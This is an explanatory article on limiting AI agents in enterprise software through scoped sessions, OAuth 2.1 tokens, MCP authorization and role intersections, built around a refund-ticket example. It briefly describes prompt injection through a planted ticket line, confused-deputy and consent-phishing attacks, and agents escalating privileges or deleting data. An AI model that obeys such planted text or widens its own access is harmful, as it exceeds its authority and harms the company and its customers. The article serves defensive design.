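# Scoped sessions and short-lived credentials for AI agents in enterprise software

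## What are scopes, roles, sessions and tokens, and why do AI agents need them?

Scoped sessions and short-lived credentials are two ways to limit what an AI agent can do inside a company's software. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through other programs. A scoped session gives the agent only the permissions its current task needs, and only while the task lasts. A short-lived credential is a digital pass that stops working after minutes or hours. Companies developed both before language models existed, to limit what employees and ordinary programs could access. The same methods can now be applied to agents that read email, update customer records and move money.

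### What an agent does inside business software

An agent works in a loop. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes software that takes in instructions, fetches more context from other systems, processes the results, sometimes takes an action, and returns a response. The agent may fetch data for the model many times before it finishes. Each request it makes to another program is a tool call, which consists of an operation (such as "refund") and its arguments (such as the amount and the recipient). Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. The paper considers uses ranging from managing calendars and assessing policy documents to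 analyzing security data and deploying software.

For example, a customer complains of a $40 overcharge, and the complaint becomes ticket 311 in the company's customer database. A support agent reads the ticket, looks up one invoice to confirm the error, and issues a $40 refund through the billing system.

| Step | System | What the step needs | What it does not need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket 311 | Customer database | Read access to that ticket | Other customers' tickets; exporting, editing or deleting records |
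| Look up the invoice | Billing system | Read access to that invoice | Other invoices; changing an invoice |
| Issue the refund | Billing system | One refund of up to $40 against that invoice | Larger refunds; refunds on other invoices; changing bank details |

Once the refund has gone through, the agent no longer needs any of these permissions. How precisely a company can grant them depends on the software. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues noted in *Role-Based Access Control Models* (1996) that a permission can range from access to an entire subnetwork to access to one field of one record.

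### Credentials and scopes

Before the billing system pays out, it has to establish who is asking (authentication) and decide what they may do (authorization). *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines both terms in its glossary, along with "principal", the entity to which a system grants authorizations and therefore the unit of accountability. Even if the billing system authenticates an agent correctly, poor authorization may let that agent refund any amount to anyone.

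The simplest credential is an API key. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs, and the key is a fixed string that the caller sends with each request. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* points out that any person or program that has the key can use it, so the key does not prove identity. The post also describes API keys as giving broad, unscoped access to a service, though some services let customers restrict a key. An API key is usually a long-lived credential, which means it works for months or until someone revokes it.

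OAuth is a standard for giving a program limited access without giving it a password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of the latest version, lists the problems with sharing passwords with applications. The application has to store the password. It gets far more access than it needs, and the owner cannot limit that access to certain data or a set period. To cut off one application, the owner must change the password, which cuts off all the others too.

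Under OAuth, the application instead gets an access token, a credential that carries specific permissions and expires after a set time, usually minutes or hours. An authorization server issues the token after checking identity and consent. A resource server, which holds the data or functions, checks the token on each request. The billing system is the resource server in the refund example. OAuth covers only authorization, so a company that wants to verify who its users are also needs an authentication protocol, such as OpenID Connect.

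Since access tokens expire quickly, the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the application uses to obtain new access tokens. The application sends it only to the authorization server, never to resource servers such as the billing system. Each new access token can carry the same permissions as the original grant or fewer. With a refresh token, an agent can work all day using access tokens that each last ten minutes.

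Most of these tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A sender-constrained token works only with a cryptographic key held by the client it was issued to, so a thief who copies the token but lacks the key cannot use it. Hardt and colleagues recommend sender-constrained tokens but do not require them.

A scope is a named permission attached to a token, such as reading calendar events. The application requests scopes, the authorization server decides which to grant, and the resource server must enforce them. OAuth itself defines no scope names and leaves them to each authorization server or to extensions of the standard. If a billing vendor offers only a single scope called "billing", an agent given a token to look up one invoice can also use it to issue refunds, because the company has no narrower scope to request.

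### Roles, sessions and least privilege

Companies usually base permissions on jobs. In role-based access control (RBAC), administrators grant permissions to roles, such as "refund clerk", and then assign those roles to people or programs. When a clerk changes departments, the administrator changes the clerk's role rather than editing individual permissions.

The word "session" has a precise meaning in RBAC. Sandhu and colleagues define it as a mapping from one user to some of the roles that the user holds. Let UA be the set of (user, role) pairs that records who holds which role, and let PA be the set of (permission, role) pairs that records what each role allows. For a session s, user(s) is the user who opened it and roles(s) is the set of roles active in it. The model requires that

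roles(s) ⊆ { r | (user(s), r) ∈ UA }

which means that a user can activate only roles that they already hold. The permissions available in the session are then the union of the permissions of the active roles:

permissions(s) = ⋃ { p | (p, r) ∈ PA }, taken over every r in roles(s)

Suppose the support agent holds three roles: ticket reader, refund clerk and account administrator. Only the administrator role allows deleting customer records. For ticket 311, the agent opens a session with only the ticket reader and refund clerk roles active. If it then tries to delete a customer record, the request fails because the administrator role is inactive, even though the agent holds it. Sandhu and colleagues intended sessions to be used this way, so that a user with a powerful role can normally keep it switched off and activate it when needed. They wrote about human users, but remarked that the concept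 could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots".

In the base model of role-based access control, the user alone decides which roles to activate, can change them mid-session, and can end the session at will. This suits an employee who wants protection from their own mistakes, but it suits an agent badly, because an attacker who has gained influence over the agent can get it to activate the administrator role too. For an agent, something other than the language model should therefore choose the permissions and end the session. In this stricter sense, a permission-scoped session is a limited period of work in which the agent holds a chosen subset of permissions that expire when the session ends.

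The principle behind all this is least privilege. In the 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They mainly wanted to limit the damage from an accident or error, but they also noted that investigators would have fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. As Sandhu and colleagues acknowledged, RBAC can support least privilege but cannot guarantee it, because an administrator can always give a role too many permissions.

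### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent can use a person's login, its own account, or a delegated grant that names both the person and the agent. The choice determines how much the agent can access and whose name appears in the logs.

Using the person's login is the easiest option to set up, and NIST reports that it has quickly become common. The agent can then reach everything the person can, and the systems it uses may be unable to tell the two apart. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical physician's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as a physician and gives it access to every patient record, including a video assessment. The agent can only process text, so it recommends a diagnosis without using the video. It adds a standard caveat, but the physician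 overlooks it and may choose the wrong treatment. If the portal had identified the agent as text-only, it could have flagged the video for human review.

Giving the agent its own account fixes the logs. OAuth supports this with client credentials, which let a program request access that the company has already arranged with the authorization server. But an agent that serves a whole support team needs enough permissions for all of the team's work. A trainee who is not allowed to issue refunds could ask the agent to issue one, and the billing system would receive a valid request from an authorized account. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks authority tricks it into using its own.

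A delegated grant identifies both the user and the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a grant as a delegation of part of the user's authority to an agent, under stated conditions and within the organization's policies. It distinguishes a grant from an approval, which is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation or of a wider grant. An existing OAuth extension provides a format for delegation. According to the software vendor Diagrid, the person remains the subject of the token, while a field called "act", for actor, names the agent. The billing system can then identify which employee a request comes from and which agent sent it, and can refuse the request if either lacks the right to issue refunds.

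Delegation gets harder when agents hand work to other agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) state in *AI Identity* that each handover must narrow the permitted actions. They found that OAuth 2.0 handles one handover well, but that no deployed standard lets a service verify a chain of several.

### Why agents are harder to limit than ordinary integrations

A conventional integration between programs is fairly easy to restrict. A programmer has written down every call it can make, so an administrator can read the code and grant exactly those permissions. An agent, however, chooses its steps at run time. If the invoice number on ticket 311 turns out to be wrong, the agent may search by customer name, open two other invoices or consult a different system. Booth and colleagues ask the industry, as an open question, how to establish least privilege for an agent when the actions it will need are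 not fully predictable at deployment.

Agents also read text that strangers wrote. Zhou and Zhang observe that conventional software keeps its control logic separate from untrusted data, whereas an agent works out its next step from natural language that mixes instructions with outside information. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. The customer who opens ticket 311 might add a line telling support staff to refund the last twelve invoices as well. Zhou and Zhang propose that information be allowed to influence an agent's decisions without giving the agent any authority. Under this rule, the agent could take the invoice number from the ticket, but nothing written in the ticket could authorize a refund.

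Agents also work faster than people. An employee who misunderstands the refund policy may get a few tickets wrong before a colleague notices, but an agent could get hundreds wrong in that time. NIST adds that agents try unexpected routes to a goal, and that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a vulnerability or use a forgotten credential to gain more access, which security specialists call privilege escalation. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, named it among the risks of agentic AI when it released joint guidance with five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

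Permissions limit an agent more reliably than instructions do, because the resource server enforces them whatever the model has read or concluded. South and colleagues consider a user who pastes credit card details into a prompt and asks the agent to book a flight within a budget. The spending limit then holds only if the model follows the instruction, and a prompt injection could make it do otherwise. They would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce the limit.

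### Theft, manipulation and mistakes

Limits on an agent have to cope with a stolen credential, a manipulated agent and an honest mistake. These call for different defenses.

Someone can steal an agent's credential by copying its key or token and then use it from elsewhere, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. NIST notes that keys and tokens are often unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief who finds an ordinary API key for the billing system can keep using it until somebody revokes it. Short lifetimes and sender-constrained tokens address this threat directly.

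They do much less against a manipulated agent. The attacker doesn't need to steal the credential, because the agent itself sends the harmful request with a valid token and the right cryptographic key. The session's permissions then determine how much harm the request can do. If a line in ticket 311 causes the agent to request a $4,000 refund, the request will fail if the session allows only one refund of up to $40, but will succeed if the session has a general right to issue refunds. Manipulation can also lead to theft if the planted text gets the agent to reveal its key.

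An agent can cause harm by mistake, without any attacker. It might misread an amount, pick the wrong customer or use an unexpected tool. NIST gives the deletion of entire datasets or codebases as an example of what can happen when such an agent has broad access. Narrow permissions limit the damage, but they don't prevent incorrect actions of a kind they allow. The session for ticket 311 would block a $400 refund but allow a $40 refund to a customer the company had never overcharged.

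## How does an agent get a scoped, expiring token through OAuth 2.1?

An agent gets its token from an authorization server, usually after a person has approved the request in a web browser. The client, OAuth's term for the program that runs the language model, finds the server, sends the person there, collects the token and attaches it to each tool call. The model doesn't need to take part. In the refund example, suppose the billing system offers its functions through an MCP server, and a support employee has told the agent to deal with ticket 311.

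### Finding the authorization server

The client first requests the invoice without a token, and the billing system refuses with the status code 401 ("Unauthorized"). The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, the part of MCP's specification of 28 July 2026 that applies OAuth 2.1 to agents, includes an example of such a refusal. The example gives the scope that the request needs, which for the invoice might be "invoices:read", and the address of a document listing the authorization servers whose tokens the service accepts. If the refusal gives no address, the client looks for the document at a standard location on the billing system's site.

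The client then downloads a second document from the authorization server, which lists the addresses for consent and for tokens. An attacker could publish a false document in an honest server's name. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) therefore requires the client to check that the issuer named in the document matches the address the client used to find it. If a document from attacker.example names honest.example as its issuer, the client must reject it.

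These lookups are risky because a malicious MCP server can choose which addresses the client visits. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a server that sends the client to an internal address where cloud platforms supply credentials to the machines they host. The client fetches the page, and its later error messages may leak the contents to the attacker. The document recommends requiring encrypted connections and blocking private network addresses.

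### Registering the client

The authorization server also has to identify the application making the request. Each application has a client identifier, but it is public, so it doesn't prove the application's identity by itself. If the company has already registered its support application with the authorization server, the application uses the identifier from that registration.

Often the application and the authorization server have no earlier relationship. For this case, the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends client metadata documents. The application's developer publishes a small file on the web, and the file's address serves as the client identifier. The file gives the application's name and its redirect addresses, where the authorization server may send the browser after the employee consents. The server downloads the file, checks that the identifier inside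 matches the address exactly, and refuses any redirect address the file does not list. Without this last check, an attacker could start a request in the application's name and have the response sent to their own site.

Metadata documents replace Dynamic Client Registration, in which the client registers itself automatically and receives a new identifier. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision deprecated Dynamic Client Registration but kept it for authorization servers that don't yet support metadata documents. MCP's maintainers now allow at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it.

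A metadata document cannot protect an application that runs on the employee's computer from impersonation. Such an application usually receives the authorization response at a local address, and another program on the same machine can use the same public identifier and listen at a local address. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* therefore requires the authorization server to show the employee where the response will go, and recommends an extra warning if every listed address is local.

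### Consent and PKCE

The client now opens the employee's browser at the authorization server. Its request specifies the application, the scope "invoices:read", the redirect address and the billing system. The employee logs in there, so the agent never handles the password, and then chooses on a consent screen whether to let the support application read invoices. If the employee agrees, the server sends the browser back to the application with a temporary authorization code. The client exchanges this code for a token directly with the server, which keeps the token out of the browser.

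The code does pass through the browser, and an attacker may be able to copy it there. Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal, in *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients* (2015), published the defense that OAuth 2.1 now builds in, known as PKCE. The client makes up a long random string, the verifier, and computes a second string from it, the challenge:

challenge = BASE64URL(SHA256(ASCII(verifier)))

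SHA-256 is a one-way function. Anyone can compute the challenge from the verifier, but nobody can feasibly work backwards. BASE64URL only rewrites the result in characters that are safe in a web address. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The client generates the verifier and keeps it. Hardt and colleagues recommend 32 random bytes, which become 43 characters.
2. The client sends the challenge, through the browser, with the request for consent.
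3. The authorization server stores the challenge alongside the code it issues.
4. The client sends the code and the verifier directly to the authorization server.
5. The server applies the formula to the verifier and issues a token only if the result equals the stored challenge.

In the OAuth 2.1 draft's example, the browser carries a challenge that begins "6fdkQaPm", and the client later sends the server a verifier that begins "3641a2d1". An attacker watching the browser would see the code and the challenge, but not the verifier that the server requires.

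PKCE also blocks code injection, in which an attacker takes a code from one login and inserts it into another person's login on the genuine client. The client sends the verifier from its own login, which doesn't match the challenge stored with the stolen code, so the server refuses the request. Each code works only once, and Hardt and colleagues recommend that it expire within ten minutes. If a second valid request arrives with the same code, the server must deny it and should revoke the tokens already issued for that code.

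An agent that connects to many services is also vulnerable to a mix-up attack at this point. If an attacker controls the authorization server for one of those services, such as a survey tool, they may be able to trick the client into sending that server a code issued by the company's legitimate server. To prevent this, the client records the expected issuer before it opens the browser. The legitimate server includes its issuer identifier in the response, and the client stops if that identifier doesn't match the issuer it recorded.

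None of this helps when the attacker starts the login. In consent phishing, which Hardt and colleagues added to the draft in September 2026, an attacker registers their own application and emails the employee a link to the company's genuine consent page. The employee logs in normally, perhaps with a hardware key, and approves. The attacker's application generated the verifier, so PKCE works as designed and the attacker gets a valid token. The draft recommends limiting which scopes each application may request, checking who developed it before allowing sensitive scopes, and making grants easy to review and revoke. These measures depend on an administrator or employee noticing something wrong and are weaker than a cryptographic check.

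### What the token contains

The authorization server returns an access token and sometimes a refresh token. If it grants fewer scopes than the client requested, it must tell the client which scopes it granted. The access token can be a random string that the billing system looks up with the authorization server, or a signed package of data that the billing system reads itself, because OAuth does not specify a format. *RFC 9068*, a technical standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines a common format for signed tokens based on the JSON Web Token (JWT).

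Decoded, the token for ticket 311 might look like this, with the web addresses shortened:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.example.com",
  "sub": "employee-482",
  "aud": "billing.example.com/mcp",
  "client_id": "support.example.com/client.json",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "iat": 1796119200,
  "exp": 1796119800,
  "jti": "c41f0932"
}
```

The times count seconds from the start of 1970. The server issued this token at 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, and it expires ten minutes later. The "jti" field is a serial number for the token.

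| Field | Meaning | Attack it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The authorization server that issued the token | An attacker sets up another authorization server and issues tokens from it |
| sub (subject) | The employee whose authority the agent uses | The agent names a different employee in its request to gain that person's access |
| aud (audience) | The service that may accept the token | Someone takes a token meant for one service and presents it to another |
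| scope | The kinds of operation the token permits | A manipulated agent tries to issue refunds with a token for reading invoices |
| exp (expiry) | The time at which the token stops working | A thief finds the token in last month's logs and tries to use it |

The fields can be trusted only because the authorization server signs them. If a thief changes the expiry time, the signature no longer matches. Anyone who obtains an ordinary signed token can still read its contents, because signing does not encrypt them.

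When a program logs in by itself, with no employee involved, the token's subject field should identify the program. Hardt and colleagues warn that if an application can choose its own identifier, a malicious one may choose an employee's, and a billing system that cannot distinguish a program's token from an employee's may give the application that employee's access.

### The billing system's checks

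The client repeats its request for the invoice, this time with the token attached. The billing system verifies the token's signature and issuer, then checks that the token lists it as the audience, has not expired and covers reading invoices. All the checks pass, so the billing system returns the invoice.

The client also has to attach the token to every later request. Earlier versions of MCP had their own sessions, but the July 2026 revision removed them. An MCP server that needs to remember something between requests, such as a half-completed refund, now gives the client a reference number to send back. The specification forbids servers from treating this number as proof of identity, because an attacker might guess or copy it. Servers should tie the number to the user named in the token. Because the protocol no longer has sessions, the agent's tokens and the company's policy have to define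 any permission-scoped session.

Next the agent tries to issue the $40 refund. The token only covers reading, so the billing system rejects the request with a 403 ("Forbidden") error that lists the missing scope, perhaps "refunds:create". The client requests a new token from the authorization server, the employee approves the extra permission, and the client retries the refund. MCP calls this step-up authorization. It means the employee does not have to approve refunds at the start of a task that may not need one.

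Step-up can leave a long-running agent with more permissions than its current task needs. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that the client request the new scope together with all the scopes it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. Over a day of varied tickets, the agent's permissions can only grow. OAuth lets a client use its refresh token to get an access token with fewer scopes, but the step-up procedure doesn't call for this. A company that wants permissions to end with the task would have to start each ticket with a fresh, narrow grant.

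If a service refuses a request without naming a scope, the client should request every scope listed in the service's public document. Under the specification, that list is meant to contain the minimum for basic use. If a billing vendor lists every scope it offers, each agent will request them all on first contact.

The "refunds:create" scope doesn't limit how much an agent can refund or on which invoice. To restrict those, the billing system needs its own limits or support for Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for finer permissions.

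### Refresh tokens and stolen tokens

When the access token expires at 10:10, the client uses its refresh token to get another without involving the employee. A stolen refresh token is therefore more useful to an attacker than a stolen access token.

A stolen refresh token is less useful to a thief if it belongs to a confidential client, such as an application on a company server, because the client's own credentials must be presented with it. A public client, such as a program on a laptop, has no such credentials, so OAuth 2.1 requires its refresh tokens to be either sender-constrained or rotated. With rotation, each refresh token works only once, and the server issues a replacement every time.

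Suppose a thief copies refresh token R1 from the employee's laptop and uses it first. The server issues R2 to the thief and cancels R1. When the genuine client later presents R1, the server detects that the token was already cancelled. It cannot determine which of the two is the thief, so it revokes R2 and the whole grant, and the employee has to log in again.

Rotation catches the theft only if both the thief and the client use the stolen refresh token. If the agent finishes ticket 311 and its client never refreshes again, the thief can keep exchanging each refresh token for the next one until the grant ends. Hardt and colleagues recommend that refresh tokens expire after a period without use, but the thief's own refreshes count as use. Ending the grant at a fixed time, or revoking it when the task is complete, would stop the thief from refreshing.

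Sender-constrained tokens make the copy useless in the first place. OAuth 2.1 recommends two ways to build them, for access tokens as well as refresh tokens:

- **Mutual TLS** uses the encryption protocol behind secure websites. Normally only the website proves its identity with a certificate. Under mutual TLS the client presents one as well, and the authorization server ties the token to that certificate. The billing system accepts the token only over a connection that uses the same certificate.
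- **DPoP** (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) works inside the request instead. The client creates a pair of keys, and the authorization server ties the token to the public one. With each request, the client uses the private key to sign a short statement of the operation type, the address and the time. The billing system checks this signature against the key named in the token.

Mutual TLS and DPoP protect better against leaks than against a full break-in, because a thief who controls the client's machine may be able to use the private key as well as the token. The core MCP specification has clients send ordinary bearer tokens and doesn't require either method beyond what OAuth already recommends.

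### One token for one service

A large company may have one authorization server for its calendar, customer database and billing system. If all three accept any token from that server, an attacker who breaks into the calendar service can collect the tokens that arrive there and try them on the billing system.

Resource indicators, an OAuth extension from 2020, prevent this. The client sends a "resource" parameter with the address of the service where it will use the token, and the authorization server writes that address into the token's audience field. MCP requires clients to send the parameter in both the consent request and the token request, even if the authorization server ignores it. It also requires the MCP server to reject any token that it cannot confirm was issued for it. If the company's authorization server ignores the parameter, a billing system that follows the rules may have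 to reject legitimate agents, which may tempt the company to turn off the check.

The same principle rules out token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the client's token to another service. If the billing system needs to contact an outside payment processor to pay the refund, it must not send the agent's token there. It has to get a separate token from the processor's authorization server, or use token exchange to get one from its own authorization server if the processor accepts such tokens. According to Model Context Protocol guidance, forwarding lets a client get around rate limits and monitoring that depend on the token's audience, makes the processor's logs misleading about who sent the request, and lets someone with a stolen token use the MCP server as a relay for taking data.

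Correct audiences do not prevent every confused deputy. The same guidance describes an attack on MCP servers that act as a go-between, or proxy, for an outside service:

1. The proxy uses one fixed client identifier with the outside service, whichever agent is asking. An employee approves access once, and the service leaves a cookie in the employee's browser to remember this.
2. An attacker registers a malicious client with the proxy and sends the employee a link.
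3. The employee clicks. The outside service sees its cookie and the familiar identifier, and skips the consent screen.
4. The proxy issues an authorization code for the attacker's client, and the browser delivers it to the attacker's site. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now use the outside service as the employee.

The failure in this sequence is that the employee consented to a different application. Every token can still have the right issuer, audience and expiry. MCP requires such proxies to get consent separately for each client before contacting the outside service, and to name the client and the scopes on the consent page.

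### What OAuth 2.1 changes, and its status

OAuth 2.1 adds little that is new. It combines OAuth 2.0, published in October 2012, with later extensions and removes the features that *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley et al., 2025) identifies as insecure.

OAuth 2.1 removes two ways of getting a token, the implicit grant and the password grant. In the implicit grant, the authorization server sent the access token directly through the browser, where it could leak and where the server could not tie it to a client's key. In the password grant, the user typed a password into the application itself, which OAuth was designed to avoid.

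OAuth 2.1 also tightens other rules. PKCE, previously an optional extension, is now required except for confidential clients that use a comparable safeguard from OpenID Connect. Redirect addresses must match the registered ones exactly, apart from the port number on a local address. Clients may no longer put tokens in web addresses, which browsers and servers tend to record. Public clients may no longer use refresh tokens that work repeatedly for anyone who holds them.

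As of early December 2026, OAuth 2.1 is still an Internet-Draft, meaning that the IETF has not yet approved it as a standard and the text may still change. The current version is the sixteenth, dated 3 September 2026, and its section on browser-based applications still contains a placeholder. The working group planned to submit the draft in December 2026 to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves IETF standards. Companies do not need to wait for approval, because most of OAuth 2.1's rules already exist in published RFCs.

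The delay causes small mismatches. MCP's July 2026 specification refers to the thirteenth version of the draft. The sixteenth version requires authorization servers to include their name in the response to a consent request, to defend against mix-up attacks, but MCP only recommends this. An MCP client may skip the check if a server neither includes its name nor advertises that it will. MCP's maintainers expect to require the name in a later revision.

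### How much of this MCP makes mandatory

| Measure | Status in the July 2026 specification |
|---|---|
| Having any authorization at all | Optional |
| Checking that a token was issued for this MCP server | Mandatory |
| Passing a client's token on to another service | Prohibited |
| Using PKCE, and stopping if the authorization server does not support it | Mandatory for clients |
| Naming the target service when requesting a token | Mandatory for clients |
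| Rotating the refresh tokens of public clients | Mandatory for authorization servers |
| Giving access tokens a short lifetime | Recommended |
| Requesting only the scopes an operation needs | Recommended |
| Using client metadata documents | Recommended |
| Enterprise-managed authorization | Optional extension |

The mandatory rules apply only to software that supports the authorization part of the specification, so an MCP server can accept requests from anyone, without a token, and still comply with the protocol. For servers that do use tokens, the strictest rules cover where a token works and who can obtain it. Narrow scope and early expiry limit an agent most directly, but they are only recommendations, and the specification does not define how short a token's lifetime should be. A company could follow every mandatory rule and still give its agent a month-long token that covers the whole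 billing system.

MCP adopted most of these rules in stages. According to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, it has required audience-bound tokens since mid-2025. The November 2025 revision introduced client metadata documents and a standard way to ask for extra consent during a task, as Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) explains. The July 2026 revision included the issuer check and made explicit that a client must not reuse its registration credentials with a different authorization server.

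### When the company gives consent instead of the employee

Consent screens become tiresome when each employee must approve each service. They also leave the security team with no central control, since access is whatever each employee happened to approve. An employee could even connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. MCP's maintainers declared an alternative stable in June 2026. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes how it works through the company's identity provider, the system that employees already use to log in to their work applications:

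1. The employee logs in to the agent's application through the identity provider, and the client keeps the proof of login.
2. The client sends this proof to the identity provider and asks for access to the billing system.
3. The identity provider checks company policy, including the employee's groups and roles. If the policy allows access, it issues a signed grant called an ID-JAG.
4. The client takes the grant to the billing system's authorization server, which verifies it and issues an access token.

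The employee does not see a consent screen for the billing system, and the client does not receive a token if the policy denies access. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic added it to Claude and Microsoft added it to Visual Studio Code, but clients do not turn it on by default. Model Context Protocol maintainers listed Asana, Atlassian, Figma and Linear among the first services to support it.

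This arrangement gives administrators better control over which employees can connect agents to which services, and it removes the consent screen that phishing exploits. It is less effective at limiting permissions to what a task needs. The identity provider grants access by group and role, so an employee who is allowed to issue refunds of any size can end up with an agent that can do the same, even when a ticket needs only one $40 refund.

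The extension's documentation also says that revoking an employee's access takes effect immediately. This is true for new tokens, but a billing system that verifies signed tokens itself, without checking each one with the authorization server, would keep accepting an existing token until it expires.

Some agents run with no employee present, such as one that checks for duplicate invoices each night. A second optional extension supports these agents through OAuth's client credentials grant, in which the agent's application logs in as itself. An administrator must set the agent's permissions in advance, because nobody is there to approve a step-up request.

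### Local MCP servers

Many MCP servers run on the user's computer, where the client starts them as ordinary programs and communicates with them directly instead of over a network. The specification recommends that these servers not follow the OAuth procedure and instead take their credentials "from the environment", which often means a settings variable on the machine. The June 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) contained the same exemption.

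This makes some sense, since a local program doesn't need a web login to talk to another program that the same user has started. But the local server usually has to contact a remote service. If the support agent reached the billing system through a local server, that server might hold a long-lived API key with access to every invoice. MCP would not require the key to have an audience, a scope or an expiry time.

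A local MCP server is also a risk because it runs on the user's machine, often with direct access to the system, and an attacker can hide a malicious command in the configuration that starts it. Since November 2025, MCP has called for clients to get the user's explicit consent before installing or running one.

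## How do roles and sessions narrow what an agent can touch in business software?

A token's scope is only one limit on an agent's request. The employee behind the request has roles, the company may cap what the agent can do for anyone, the session has its own set of granted permissions, and the billing system has rules for every caller. In a well-designed system, a request succeeds only if it stays within all of these limits.

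### The intersection rule

Treat each limit as the set of requests it permits. Let U be the requests that the employee's roles allow, A the requests within the agent's ceiling (the most this agent may do for anyone), S the requests that the session's grant covers, and R the requests that the billing system's own rules accept. The agent's effective permissions E are the intersection of the four:

E = U ∩ A ∩ S ∩ R

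Suppose ticket 311 concerns invoice 8842. The employee may read invoices, issue refunds of up to $500 and change customers' bank details. The agent's ceiling allows it to read invoices and refund up to $200. The session allows it to read invoice 8842 and refund up to $40 against it. The billing system rejects a second refund of the same charge.

| Request | Employee (U) | Ceiling (A) | Session (S) | Billing rules (R) | Result |
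|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 8842 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Refund $40 on invoice 8842 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Refund $40 on invoice 8843 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Refund $400 on invoice 8842 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Refused |
| Change the customer's bank details | Yes | No | No | Yes | Refused |
| Refund $40 that a colleague has already refunded | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

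Adding another set to an intersection can only remove requests, so one limit can reduce the damage from a mistake in another. If someone mistakenly gives the session a general right to issue refunds, the ceiling still prevents the agent from refunding more than $200. If a trainee who may not issue refunds asks an agent for one, U contains no refunds, so E contains none either and the agent can't issue it. But a single limit set too tightly will block legitimate work.

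A fixed set of permitted actions also can't limit how many times the agent takes each one. The session should allow one $40 refund, but a set that contains "refund $40 on invoice 8842" permits it any number of times. The billing system's rule against double refunds helps in this case, but in general something has to track what the agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system called Bounded Agents that tracks a session's history and budget and rejects forbidden combinations of actions.

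Now suppose the company gives the agent the password of a shared administrator account. The billing system can't tell which employee is asking, so U becomes the administrator's permissions, which cover nearly everything. It can't tell the agent from the account's other users either, so there is no separate identity to which the company could attach a ceiling. Nobody has opened a narrowed session, so S disappears as well. What remains is roughly:

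E = Administrator ∩ R

Of the four refused requests in the table, only the double refund still fails. The trainee can get refunds through the agent, and the logs record every action under the administrator's name.

### Narrowed sessions in three products

Vendors differ in which sets of permissions they intersect, and some leave one out. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* uses two sets, so an application acting for a signed-in user can do only what both the user and the application are allowed to do.

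GitHub, which hosts software projects in repositories, limits an application acting for a user to what both the application and the user are allowed to do. If the application can reach repositories A and B and the user can reach B and C, GitHub issues a token that works only on B. If the application may write to B but the user may only read it, the token allows only reading. These tokens expire after eight hours by default and come with a refresh token that lasts six months.

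The client can ask GitHub to restrict such a token to a single repository. If the application or the user has no access to that repository, GitHub ignores the restriction instead of refusing the request, so the client should check which repositories the new token covers.

GitHub also issues installation tokens, with which an application acts as itself. These expire after one hour, and the client can limit each one to chosen permissions and up to 500 named repositories, within what the application already has. GitHub explains in its advice on choosing permissions that whether a request succeeds depends only on the application's permissions, so the user's own permissions no longer limit what the agent can do. A junior developer who may only read a repository could ask an agent whose installation token allows writes to change it. A user token prevents this even though it lasts eight hours, so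 the shorter-lived credential is not safer in every respect.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform, lets a program take on a role for a limited time through an operation called AssumeRole, which returns temporary credentials. The caller can attach a session policy, a list of what this particular session may do. Under AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, the session gets the intersection of the role's policy and the session policy. In the example given there, the role may list, read, write and delete files in a storage area called "productionapp", and the session policy omits deletion:

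{list, read, write, delete} ∩ {list, read, write} = {list, read, write}

The caller gives up its own permissions while using the role, so they don't affect what the session can do. If an agent uses AssumeRole to work for many employees, the company has to write each employee's limits into the session policy.

AWS also has an exception to the intersection rule. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that, within one account, permissions from a storage area's own policy add to those from the caller's policy. If the storage area's policy grants deletion directly to a named session, a session policy that merely omits deletion does not prevent it (AWS, 2025). An explicit "deny" does, because AWS gives a deny priority over any allow. A company that must keep an agent from deleting files should therefore deny deletion explicitly.

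A GitHub installation token covers everything the application can reach unless the client names repositories or permissions, and an AWS session has all of the role's permissions unless the caller attaches a session policy. A program that a manipulated model cannot control must therefore request the credentials. If the agent can call AssumeRole itself, a prompt injection could get it to open a session with no policy attached.

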